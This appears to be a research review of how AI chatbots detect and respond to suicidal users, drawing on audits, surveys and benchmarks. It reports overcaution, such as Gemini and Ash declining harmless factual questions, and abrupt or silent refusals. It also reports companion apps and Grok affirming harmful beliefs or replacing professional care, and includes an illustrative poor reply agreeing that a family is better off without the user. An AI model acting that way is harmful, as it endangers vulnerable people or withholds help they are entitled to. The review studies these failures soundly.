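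Even if a company never decides how heavily its model should weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals, the model's recommendations will imply some ratio between the two. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, gave models a set of mostly medical cases and asked how likely each was to need emergency care and, separately, what they would recommend. They compared the answers to infer each model's ratio, which varied widely between models and changed with how much a model reasoned.

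An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recognised only 48% of emergencies. Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service, to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless referral. The model then sent roughly 50% more of the true emergencies to emergency care, without making more needless referrals. They could not test the service itself, and their cases were not specifically about suicide, but a developer can use the same method to find out how its chatbot weighs missed emergencies against needless referrals.

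### The middle of the range

Much of the debate about detection goes back to a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues, which tested models from 2024. Thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk, and the researchers asked each of three models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, every question 100 times (Live Science, *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*). The experts rated the risk that someone would use an answer to enable a suicide, not the state of the person asking (Psychiatric News, 2025).

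ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and neither they nor Gemini answered the very-high-risk ones. For questions between those two levels, how often the chatbots answered did not meaningfully follow the experts' risk ratings. Gemini often declined even harmless questions, such as how many people die by suicide in the United States each year.

Stamatis and colleagues later put the same questions to newer models and to Ash. The table gives the share of direct answers:

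| Experts' rating | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 89–93% | 89–93% | 89–93% | 27% |
| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 answered less often as the risk rose, a gradation the 2024 models lacked, but GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and they present its caution as a strength. But Ash also avoided directly answering nearly all of the lowest-risk questions, which doesn't help a person looking for basic facts about suicide.

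Weilnhammer and colleagues tested how well 15 chatbots judged the urgency of a person's situation, rather than the question the person asked. They used 112 invented cases, including psychosis, eating disorders, drug problems and suicidal thoughts. The chatbots correctly identified 94% of emergencies but only 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Of their errors, 97% overestimated the urgency. Clinicians also agreed less with one another about cases of intermediate urgency, so some of the chatbots' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

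The chatbots ranked the cases in similar orders of urgency and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels. When the researchers adjusted those thresholds for each chatbot, accuracy improved without more missed emergencies. The problem therefore looks easier to solve than it did in 2025, since moving a threshold is easier than teaching a model to tell mild cases from serious ones. Passive suicidal thoughts may be an exception. Every method Krishnan and colleagues tried did worst on the suicidal ideation posts, and they suspect that text alone often cannot distinguish a passive wish to be dead from general distress.

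When the chatbots underrated an emergency, they often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but noted that the person had no active suicidal intent. Someone who can no longer look after themselves may need immediate help even if they don't want to die. These cases were also easier than most real ones, because each chatbot received every relevant fact in a single message, typically more than 500 words long.

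### Missed cases and missing standards

Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. An AI judge picked out 800 that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash's classifier had detected 456 of them, and clinicians who reviewed the rest found 80 that it had missed. In 77 of those 80, the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway. The other three involved only self-injury.

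Two layers therefore did far better than the classifier alone. Even if all 456 of the classifier's detections were correct, it missed at least 80 of 536 cases, or 15%. The true share missed may be higher, because the clinicians saw only conversations that the AI judge had flagged. People who choose a mental health app may also write about suicide more openly than people using ChatGPT for something else.

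Few developers publish anything comparable. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 generative chatbots designed for mental health and found little reporting on how accurately they detected crises. Several had no way to identify a crisis. One, HopeBot, failed to recognise simulated suicidal messages and offered generic reassurance. Five of the studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so they provide little evidence of how well the chatbots would detect such thoughts.

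There is no agreed standard for identifying a crisis. Elbarbary and colleagues could not pool the results of the 11 studies they reviewed because the studies used such different measures of success. A company's claim of 90% detection therefore means little unless the company also explains what it counted as a case, who judged the cases and how many false flags there were.

### Other languages and cultures

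Saltz and Leibowicz cite World Health Organization figures showing that 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries, but most research on detection concerns English speakers in rich countries. Elbarbary and colleagues found no cross-cultural evaluation in any of the 11 studies they examined. Translation may not be enough, because people in different places may communicate different things through suicidal behaviour. Elbarbary and colleagues cite research in which a model of these meanings fitted Western populations but not Uganda.

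*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) found that sorting transcripts of Arabic calls into two risk categories was feasible, though milder suicidal thoughts were again harder to distinguish. Some developers adapt their systems less carefully. The review by Olisaeloka and colleagues describes a chatbot for Kenyan students whose makers trained it on synthetic conversations and on publicly available ones that nobody had adapted to Kenya.

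An overall accuracy figure can hide such failures. Suppose that 2% of users write in a language in which the classifier catches 60% of people at risk instead of 90%. Among users of that language, it misses 600 people at risk per million instead of 150, but its overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 89.4%. A company has to measure each language separately to see the difference.

### Estimating age

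Companies also try to detect which users are minors, because the rules for them are stricter and teenagers can lie about their age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* explains that ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the account's age, the times of day the person is active, their usage patterns and their stated age. The estimate can change, and according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult's account may move to the teen version until the user proves their age.

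Minors are far more common than people in crisis, so flags for age can be correct more often than flags for crisis, even if the tool is less accurate. Suppose one account in ten belongs to a minor, and the tool catches 90% of minors but wrongly flags 5% of adults. In a million accounts, it flags 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so two thirds of the flags are correct.

Those 45,000 adults still have a problem. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that ChatGPT has put some adults in its teen version, and that the outside company that verifies ages may ask for an official ID or a selfie video. Such a request is a bigger obstacle for an adult who confides in a chatbot because they are afraid of being identified than for someone planning a holiday.

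### The privacy cost of reading more

More context makes detection more accurate, but it requires a company to store or analyse more of what people confide. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, and that users often cannot tell how long a company keeps their disclosures or whether it trains models on them.

OpenAI says it keeps its safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its own evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. If a summary attributed a fictional character's plan to the novelist, the error could affect later conversations.

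Closer monitoring may also make people disclose less. Some respondents to the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues turned to AI because they feared the consequences of telling a professional. If they came to expect the same consequences from a chatbot, some would stop mentioning suicide, and the classifier would miss the people who most wanted to avoid detection.

A company can therefore reserve a user's history for decisions that need it. The current conversation is usually enough to justify showing a crisis line, but alerting a relative requires much stronger evidence. Often the chatbot can also ask the user directly. If it asks the widower how he is coping, his answer may reveal more than a month of stored conversations would, and he can decide how much to share.

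## What the system says to someone in crisis

Someone who has just told a chatbot that they want to die may read only a few more sentences before closing the chat. Those sentences have to acknowledge what the person said, find out how much danger they are in and point to help. The rules for writing them come mostly from the training of human helpers. Researchers have measured how often models follow such rules and asked users how the replies feel, but there is very little evidence on which replies change what a person in crisis does next.

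### Gatekeepers and community helpers

A gatekeeper is a layperson, such as a teacher or a religious leader, who has learned to notice when someone may be at risk of suicide and connect them to help. A well-known course, QPR, teaches gatekeepers to ask the person directly about suicide (Question), encourage them to accept help (Persuade) and connect them to it (Refer). Saltz and Leibowicz note that people sometimes compare QPR to CPR. One person they consulted asked whether chatbots might act as gatekeepers rather than emergency services.

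Kaveladze and colleagues, who accuse some companies of designing replies to limit liability, turn this tradition into rules for chatbots:

| Community-helper principle | Rule for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Investigate warning signs | Ask directly about the level of risk and respond in proportion |
| Engage and connect | Stay supportive before and during a referral, without encouraging over-reliance |
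| Facilitate referral | Work out with the user a next step that is feasible and culturally familiar |
| Provide initial support | If the user is willing, make a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line |
| Reduce stigma | Talk openly about mental health and do not refuse difficult topics |
| Acknowledge limitations | Be open about privacy and limits, and explain that trained people are more reliable |

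The paper quotes an early account of the approach that was "against formal referral as a standard operating procedure" and looked for the places where troubled people already seek help. For a chatbot's user, those places might be a local peer group, a housing service or a support line for LGBTQ+ people.

The analogy between a teacher and a chatbot is limited because a teacher usually knows the pupil, can see their face and can walk with them to the school nurse. A chatbot can use the same script but has none of these advantages, so good results from human gatekeepers would not show that a chatbot would do as well.

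### Acknowledge the person, then ask directly

The reply should begin by briefly acknowledging what the user wrote, in the user's own terms. *EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,478 conversations between volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American support service, and Black texters who were grieving. It used a language model to label the emotion in each message, then compared the texter's distress before and after each volunteer message. Distress tended to fall in the texter's next message when the volunteer had reflected their feelings, and to rise slightly when the volunteer had asked a question.

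A texter sounding more distressed after a question is weak evidence against asking questions. A good question invites someone to describe the worst of what they feel, so their next message may sound worse even if the conversation is helping. Volunteers also choose when to ask, and the model sometimes misread the texters.

Gatekeepers learn to ask about suicide in plain words because a vague question is easy to deflect. People often worry that asking will plant the idea, but research with human interviewers has generally not found that it does. The answer also determines what the chatbot should do next. A clinician interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) listed what professionals try to establish: whether the person has a plan, intends to act on it, has the means and has tried before. Asking all of this at once would sound like an admission form, so the chatbot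 should start with suicide and immediate safety. If the person has already hurt themselves, the chatbot should give the emergency number first, before expressing sympathy or saying anything else.

In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 models for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Every conversation opened with the user disclosing suicidal thoughts, but only 72.6% of the models' first replies asked about the user's safety.

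### Withhold dangerous detail and do not agree with despair

Suicide prevention organisations publish safe messaging guidelines, mainly for journalists and campaigners. These advise writers to leave out details of methods, to avoid presenting suicide as a solution or as the inevitable result of a single cause, and to say where readers can find help. The guidelines are based on evidence that some news coverage leads to imitation. The case for leaving out methods is stronger in a private conversation, because the only reader may already be at risk and can ask follow-up questions. But a chatbot can't drop the subject, as a newspaper can, without leaving the person unanswered.

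A chatbot can withhold a harmful detail and still answer. OpenAI's version of this, called "safe completions", trains the model to help as far as it safely can, for instance with a partial or general answer. If a user asks about a method of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot can decline to discuss it, ask what has happened tonight and suggest putting anything dangerous out of reach.

Current models are good at this kind of restraint. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, each with a checklist of what a good final reply should contain. A panel of language models then marked 25 models against the checklists, giving more weight to more important items. The median model earned 94.5% of the marks for avoiding harmful content and 98.2% for not moralising.

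Agreeing with despair is harder to avoid, because a sympathetic reply can slide into it. A chatbot can accept that someone is exhausted and frightened without accepting that nothing will ever change. Short tests may not catch a model that slips into agreement. Rein and colleagues also had testers try to provoke bad behaviour from one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in conversations of about 40 exchanges. They succeeded in 18 of 20 conversations, most often by getting the model to flatter or go along with them. These were deliberate attacks on a single model, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

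### Name help, admit limits and stay

A reply should name a particular source of help and say how to reach it. Almost all models now do this. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, 99.7% of first replies recommended outside help, and nearly all of those named a specific resource, such as a crisis line.

DistressBench's clinicians wanted responses to offer more than a phone number, and the median model earned 70.3% of the marks for practical resources. Even when models fully recognised the crisis, they missed at least one recommended step in 35.3% of conversations. But when Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these cases, the models had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, though it was often generic or incomplete.

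It is unclear whether a generic referral achieves much. In the survey of 202 adults by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support were not detectably more likely to say they had contacted a professional. People whose chatbots had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to say they had contacted someone they trusted. This may be because people with good friends receive that suggestion more often, but a chatbot can easily ask "Who could you ring tonight?" as well as giving the number. Another clinician in the study by Tang and colleagues suggested that the chatbot ask which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use, because even a small choice reminds them that they can still choose.

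The reply should also state the system's limits. The people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations as the most important of seven qualities (4.46 out of 5) and emotional warmth as the least (3.99), though they valued both. Yet the median model in DistressBench earned only 8.3% of the marks for stating its limits, while the best earned 84.6%. These scores should be read with some caution because the software that drafted the checklists put an item about limits in every one, and the clinicians who marked a sample of replies agreed poorly with one another on those items.

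The limits that affect the person's immediate situation probably matter more than a standard line about the chatbot not being a therapist. Someone who has just disclosed a plan may assume that help is on its way, so the chatbot should tell them if it cannot see them or send anyone. It should also not promise secrecy, because a company may store the conversation and its reviewers may read it. In the survey, 47.5% of participants said a chatbot had promised them confidentiality, and most of those thought it should.

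Finally, the chatbot should stay in the conversation and can help the person make a safety plan. It can ask what usually sets off the urge, what has helped before, whom they could be with and how to put distance between themselves and anything dangerous. The plan should use the person's own words, and they should save it outside the chat so they have it when the app is closed. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call a crisis line is not a safety plan. Clinicians developed these plans to make with patients in person, and a plan made with a chatbot may not work as well.

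Models could also do much more to calm the situation. The median model earned 46.0% of the marks for de-escalation, and the best earned 74.6%. The survey provides limited evidence about what helps. Among the 98 participants who answered the relevant question, help with organising their thoughts was the chatbot behaviour most closely associated with having held off acting on an urge to hurt themselves.

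Following all these rules can make a reply too long. Longer replies tended to score higher in DistressBench, and the top model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the group. On a checklist, a reply gets credit for every item it includes, but a person in a suicidal crisis may not read to the end of 747 words. The most urgent content therefore belongs in the first few lines, and the safety plan can wait for the next message.

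### Three designs

The simplest design is a fixed refusal with a hotline. Saltz and Leibowicz, who compared the main companies' approaches in February 2026, show an example in which a user asked a chatbot about ways to die. The chatbot replied in two sentences that it could not help because the request contained material related to self-harm, and that the user could find support at a web address. A reply like this contains nothing dangerous and is easy to check, but it does not acknowledge the person, ask whether they are safe or give them anything to respond to.

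A second design shows a banner with crisis resources while the conversation continues, as Anthropic does for Claude. The resources appear even if the model's reply is poor, and the reply can focus on what the person said. But people learn to ignore banners, and one that appears when someone mentions an old loss can feel like an accusation.

ChatGPT uses a third design, supportive engagement. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, OpenAI combined access to crisis lines with grounding exercises such as "5-4-3-2-1", in which the person names five things they can see, four they can touch, and so on through the senses. This can help someone who is panicking to settle, but the exercise doesn't show whether they have a plan, so it should come after the question about safety.

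By September 2026, the models differed in ways that the companies' published policies would not have predicted. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, the scripted user turned down the first referral and asked to keep talking. The table shows what share of the replies after that point contained each element:

| Model | Offered to continue | Asked about safety | Advised putting means out of reach | Acknowledged its limits |
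|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 29% | 1% |
| ChatGPT default model | 100% | 98% | 66% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 97% | 65% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97% | 84% | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 50% | 6% | 71% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | 11% | 0% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 5% | 6% | 94% |

Google's two models behaved very differently. DeepSeek, for which Saltz and Leibowicz had found no published policy on suicide, asked about safety far more often than either Google model. The models that engaged most were also the least likely to mention their limits, while Gemini 3.8 Flash constantly mentioned its own and did little else to help. None of the seven models did well on all four measures, although the rules are compatible with each other.

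The researchers tested these models directly, without the instructions, filters and banners that companies add to their apps. Their audit therefore cannot show whether the Gemini app still redirects people without continuing the conversation, as Google's policy described in February, or how often Claude's users see the banner.

### Whether abrupt refusal does harm

Many critics of fixed refusals assume that these responses hurt people. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, named the proposed injury "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They reason from therapy, where ending treatment without warning counts as abandonment and can revive old experiences of rejection. People also form bonds with chatbots, so a sudden switch from warmth to a scripted warning may cause shame or helplessness and discourage them from seeking help again. Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis, illustrated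 mainly by one anonymous social media post that a user wrote after a safety warning interrupted a supportive conversation.

Tang and colleagues provide a little more evidence. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Some users described shame, anger or a sense of losing a friend. A clinician worried that a hopeless person would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". But users rated examples of refusals 3.64 on average and professionals 4.07, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), both close to the neutral midpoint. Respondents expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones. The researchers had drawn the examples from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented, and only 13 of the users had themselves been refused while seeking support.

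One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help but later thought it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice. Others said they could not follow such advice, or feared a visit from the police.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), the survey Kaveladze and colleagues rely on, includes another case. It surveyed people who had used chatbots in a crisis, and one respondent was frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". They did not call, and went to sleep. Of all the respondents, 16% went to sleep after talking to a chatbot, which the researchers treat as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. The reply may have failed, or it may have annoyed someone while the worst of the crisis passed.

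These accounts make it plausible that abrupt refusals distress some people, but they do not show how many, or whether refusals lead to self-harm. A company could test this without a dangerous experiment by randomly varying the wording of refusals, keeping the crisis number in every version, and asking users afterwards how they felt and whether they had contacted anyone.

Silence is the worst form of refusal, and a test that counts only harmful replies would not record it as a failure. One of the models Rein and colleagues tested returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a filter. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was growing more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide.

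Ni and Yang propose replacing the sudden stop with stages. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis, acknowledges the feeling, describes the restriction in plain language, and offers two to four options, such as drafting a message to a friend. It also makes clear that the limits come from its design and that the user has done nothing wrong. People interviewed by Tang and colleagues wanted similar things. One praised Replika for saying that it was still learning to discuss a topic, which put the fault on the software, though such an excuse is kind only if it is true. Ni and Yang's last stage needs more care because the chatbot mentions what it and the user will build on "when you come back". A follow-up can be useful, but that wording sounds like the invitations to return that companies use to increase engagement.

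### What people at risk prefer

Varadarajan and colleagues asked their 202 participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wanted to do it. Participants ranked six replies from most to least appropriate. Three prioritised resources or a handoff: showing crisis resources immediately, acknowledging the person before showing resources, or connecting the person to a human immediately. The other three prioritised continuing the conversation: asking a few questions before tailoring the help, asking what kind of help the person wanted, or carrying on and giving resources only if the person asked for them or was in clear danger.

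The researchers subtracted the average rank of the handoff replies from the average rank of the engagement replies. Because 1 is the best rank, a positive score favours handoff. Someone who put all three handoff replies at the top would score

(4 + 5 + 6)/3 − (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = +3

The people most likely to need a handoff were the least keen on one. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk.

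A score near zero means the highest-risk group was evenly balanced, so it does not support leaving out crisis resources. Across the whole sample, the most popular reply was to acknowledge the person and then show the resources. Respondents were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% ranking it last.

These preferences are worth taking seriously because people who have been suicidal know things about such moments that designers may not, including what would make them close the app. A referral doesn't protect someone if it drives them away. The respondents were also answering a survey rather than living through a crisis, so tunnel vision is less likely to have distorted their judgment.

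But answers about an imagined case are a poor guide to what would keep someone alive. The survey asked what was appropriate for "someone", which may differ from what participants would want for themselves. It also recruited only people who already used chatbots for support, who may be unusually wary of human services. Being suicidal may itself make some people dislike handoffs, since a person who feels like a burden will not want to trouble a stranger at a crisis line.

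The system should therefore follow people's preferences on things that can safely vary, such as the tone, the order of the reply and whether to suggest a text line, a friend or a doctor. It should give anyone in immediate danger an emergency number regardless of preference. The result is also a reason to ask people what puts them off a handoff, because a chatbot can address a fear once the person has named it.

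### An ambiguous message

Suppose an American user writes at one in the morning that they have lost their job and that everyone would sleep better without them around. They ask for help with an email telling their sister they are sorry for everything. The email may be an apology for a bad month or a suicide note.

A poor reply could sound kind: "I'm so sorry. After everything that's happened, it's understandable that your family would be better off. Here's a draft: 'Dear Anna, I'm sorry for everything. You deserved better.' Shall I make it more emotional? I'm always here for you."

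A better reply would be: "Losing your job is a heavy blow, and it sounds like you're blaming yourself for a lot tonight. The feeling that you're a burden can be very convincing at this hour, but that doesn't make it true. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you are, please call or text 988 now, or call 911 if you've hurt yourself or are about to. I'm an AI, so I can't see how you are or send anyone. We can keep talking while you get hold of someone, and then come back to the email. Could you call your sister tonight?"

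| Rule | Poor reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Offers sympathy that would fit any bad news | Mentions the lost job and the self-blame |
| Ask directly | Asks only about the style of the email | Asks about suicide in plain words |
| Withhold what could aid self-harm | Drafts what may be a goodbye note | Leaves the email until the user has answered |
| Do not affirm hopelessness | Agrees that the family would be better off | Accepts the feeling but not the conclusion |
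| Name help | Names none | Gives two numbers, explains when to use each and suggests the sister |
| State limits | Claims to be "always here" | Explains that it cannot see the user or send help |
| Stay | Invites more chat with no purpose | Offers to talk while the user reaches someone |

The question in the better reply may startle a user who only wanted to apologise, and it delays the email by one message. If they answer that they are just embarrassed and tired, and nothing else suggests danger, the chatbot should believe them, write the email and not keep raising suicide. If they answer yes, the email can wait, and the chatbot should next ask whether they have a plan and whether they have anything with them that they might use.

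### Delusions, eating disorders, minors and characters

When a user has lost touch with reality, the chatbot should respond to the danger and the feeling without endorsing the belief or trying to argue them out of it. OpenAI gave the example of someone who had not slept for two nights, felt invincible and believed they could drive around the clock. In August 2025 it admitted that ChatGPT might reinforce this belief by exploring it with curiosity, and planned an update that would explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest. The chatbot should ask this person directly whether they are about to drive, and the best source of help may be a relative or an urgent medical service. It should also limit how long the conversation goes on, since another three hours of chat would keep them awake even longer. But an unusual belief is not always a delusion. A woman interviewed by Tang and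 colleagues wanted to discuss the ritual use of a prayer, and felt insulted when ChatGPT told her that it could not break curses for her.

Health advice that is harmless to many people, such as a calorie target or a fasting schedule, can help someone with an eating disorder starve themselves further. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association took down its own chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it had given them weight-loss advice. Praising someone's discipline in restricting food is the equivalent of affirming hopelessness. The safety question should cover fainting, chest pain and when the person last ate, because someone with no wish to die can still be in medical danger. For such a person, a doctor or a specialist eating disorder service is usually a better referral than a suicide line.

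For minors, Kaveladze and colleagues accept stricter safeguards and more limits on the user's freedom to choose. OpenAI says it blocks more content for users under 18. The chatbot should also steer a child towards an adult, but it should ask which adult feels safe, because a parent may be the cause of the distress. Models seem to reply about as well to children as to adults, scoring 70.7% in DistressBench when the user was under 18 and 71.0% when the user was an adult. However, the checklists for younger users differed mainly in how they framed the situation and did not test whether the help was suitable for a child.

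A chatbot that plays a character also raises the question of whether to stay in character during a crisis. Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a young person who has spent months talking to a zany alien friend and then mentions suicide. A sudden change to an official voice would be jarring, but an alien conducting a crisis intervention would be absurd. The researchers leave the answer to designers working with users and clinicians. Under the rule about limits, the chatbot should probably drop the character, because the user has to know that they are talking to software that cannot come and help. It can stay just as warm and refer to what the user has told it. It would also help to explain at the start that the chatbot will drop the character if someone may be in danger, so that the user does not take the change as punishment for what they said.

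## When the user declines help and keeps talking

Designers should expect that some users will read a careful first reply that includes a crisis number and answer that they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Each month about 3,800 people take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. Around 70% score as severe, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline, according to Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*.

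*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) found similar reluctance on Koko, an app whose users help one another manage difficult emotions. In 2017 the app identified people who seemed to be in crisis, showed them a list of crisis services and asked some of them how likely they were to use one. Only 21.8% chose "very likely". The most common reasons the rest gave were "I just want to chat" (53.1%), not wanting the police called (42.5%) and thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%).

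### Help negation

Help negation, a tendency to refuse or avoid available help that often grows stronger as people feel worse, partly explains this. In *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation*, Wilson and Deane (2010) surveyed 302 Australian university students and found that those with more suicidal thoughts were less inclined to turn to friends, family or professionals, and more inclined to turn to nobody. *Understanding suicidality and help seeking in college students*, in Physician's Weekly, reports an analysis of 24,446 US students with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, which also linked past suicidal thoughts or attempts to weaker intentions to seek help.

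*College Students' Intentions to Seek Help for Suicidal Ideation* (Yakunina and Rogers) found that, among 321 American undergraduates, neither stigma nor attitudes to treatment explained suicidal students' reluctance to seek professional help. A sense of having little social support did explain their reluctance to turn to friends and family. A chatbot that assures someone there is no shame in therapy may therefore be answering an objection they don't have. However, the study measured students' intentions, and people in a crisis may act differently.

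A refusal is often not final. The Koko app tried to address the objections of users who had not said they were "very likely" to use a crisis service. Of those who answered a follow-up survey, typically about 11 hours later, 43.3% said they had used one.

### Seventeen chatbots and ten refusals

Nepal and colleagues audited chatbot responses to such refusals in 2,550 scripted conversations. Each opened with one of 15 statements expressing passive suicidal thoughts, active suicidal thoughts or an intent to act. Whenever a reply recommended outside help, the scripted user declined it, for instance by saying the chatbot was the only one they could talk to. After ten refusals, or as soon as a reply left out the recommendation, the scripted user asked to change the subject and moved on to medieval history.

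Nearly every first reply recommended outside help, but the 17 models differed widely after that. The researchers counted how many of the user's refusals each model answered with another recommendation before it stopped, and the average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight models usually stopped after the first refusal. The table shows seven of the 17 models. Its first two columns count conversations, and its last two count replies.

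| Model | Still recommended help after ten refusals | Recommended it again after the change of subject | Asked about safety after a refusal | Asked about safety after the change of subject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 2% | 1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 82% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 89% | 97% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 55% | 99% | 54% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 34% | 98% | 2% |
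| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 1% | 84% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76% | 100% | 23% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its recommendation but hardly ever asked whether the person was safe. The four Claude models often asked about safety but stopped repeating the recommendation. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers, and the person declined. It replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked about safety, but did not mention outside help.

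The persistence score penalizes a model that pauses and tries again later, because the count ended at the first reply without a recommendation. Claude Opus 5.5 brought up outside help again in 76% of conversations once the subject had changed. It also had a perfect record on safety questions, but that record covers little more than one reply per conversation because the model nearly always dropped the referral immediately.

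The models adjusted somewhat to severity. They kept recommending help through an average of 3.0 refusals when users disclosed passive suicidal thoughts and 4.3 when users disclosed intent. After the user changed the subject to castles, the models recommended help again in 40% of the conversations involving passive thoughts and 68% of those involving intent. In almost a third of the conversations involving an intent to die, they therefore didn't mention outside help after that point.

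The most useful question is what is stopping the user from seeking help, but only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged them to do so (2.0%) asked it. A year earlier, in October 2025, OpenAI had published a good example of this kind of question, in which ChatGPT asked someone who preferred talking to AI over people what made those conversations easier. In the audit, ChatGPT's default model asked about barriers in 0.8% of its replies after a user declined help.

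Models that stopped recommending help sooner also presented themselves as the user's support more often (a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17 models). This is worrying because a person who has turned down everyone else may take the chatbot's warmth as agreement that they need nobody else. But this is one of the audit's less secure results. A language model classified which replies counted as offering this kind of support, and when three other models classified a sample, their shares ranged from 15% to 28%, compared with the original model's 35%.

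The researchers tested two versions of five models, and in all five pairs the newer version gave up sooner. The two OpenAI pairs fell by about half, while the older Claude models were already so low that they could fall almost no further. We cannot tell why from the audit. Developers may have trained their models to nag less, which is not obviously wrong, since the people surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues associated repetitive replies with stronger urges to self-harm. But a company that cuts the repetition has to replace it with something better, and the newer versions did not generally ask about barriers instead.

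A real person might explain a refusal, soften it or answer the safety question, but the script used the same wording every time. The audit also bypassed the companies' own apps, so their consumer products may do better or worse.

### Companion apps and the move from thoughts to plans

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI tested products through their public interfaces. They had a language model play six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, each at two stages, one with passive suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

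A second language model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user, agreeing with a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care. One reply could receive several flags.

| Product | Conversations with five or more flags | Average flags, passive thoughts | Average flags, explicit plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 12 | 18 |
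| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 11 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9 | 15 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 2 | 2 |

When the user had a plan, GPT-5.5 and Gemini became safer, but the companion apps and Grok became more harmful, even though mistakes are most dangerous then. A friendly character did not protect users at that point, since "Best Friend" drew slightly more flags than "Bully Cheerleader". Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harm.

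The companion apps also rarely offered a referral that the user could decline. They gave a crisis referral in only 5.4% of conversations about passive thoughts and 17.9% of those about a plan, compared with 82.9% and 96.7% for the general-purpose chatbots. The audit by Nepal and colleagues found that a first referral was nearly universal, but it did not include companion apps, so that finding should not reassure anyone about them.

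Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of harm here, although in the audit it never kept recommending outside help through all ten refusals. So persistence alone is a poor measure of safety.

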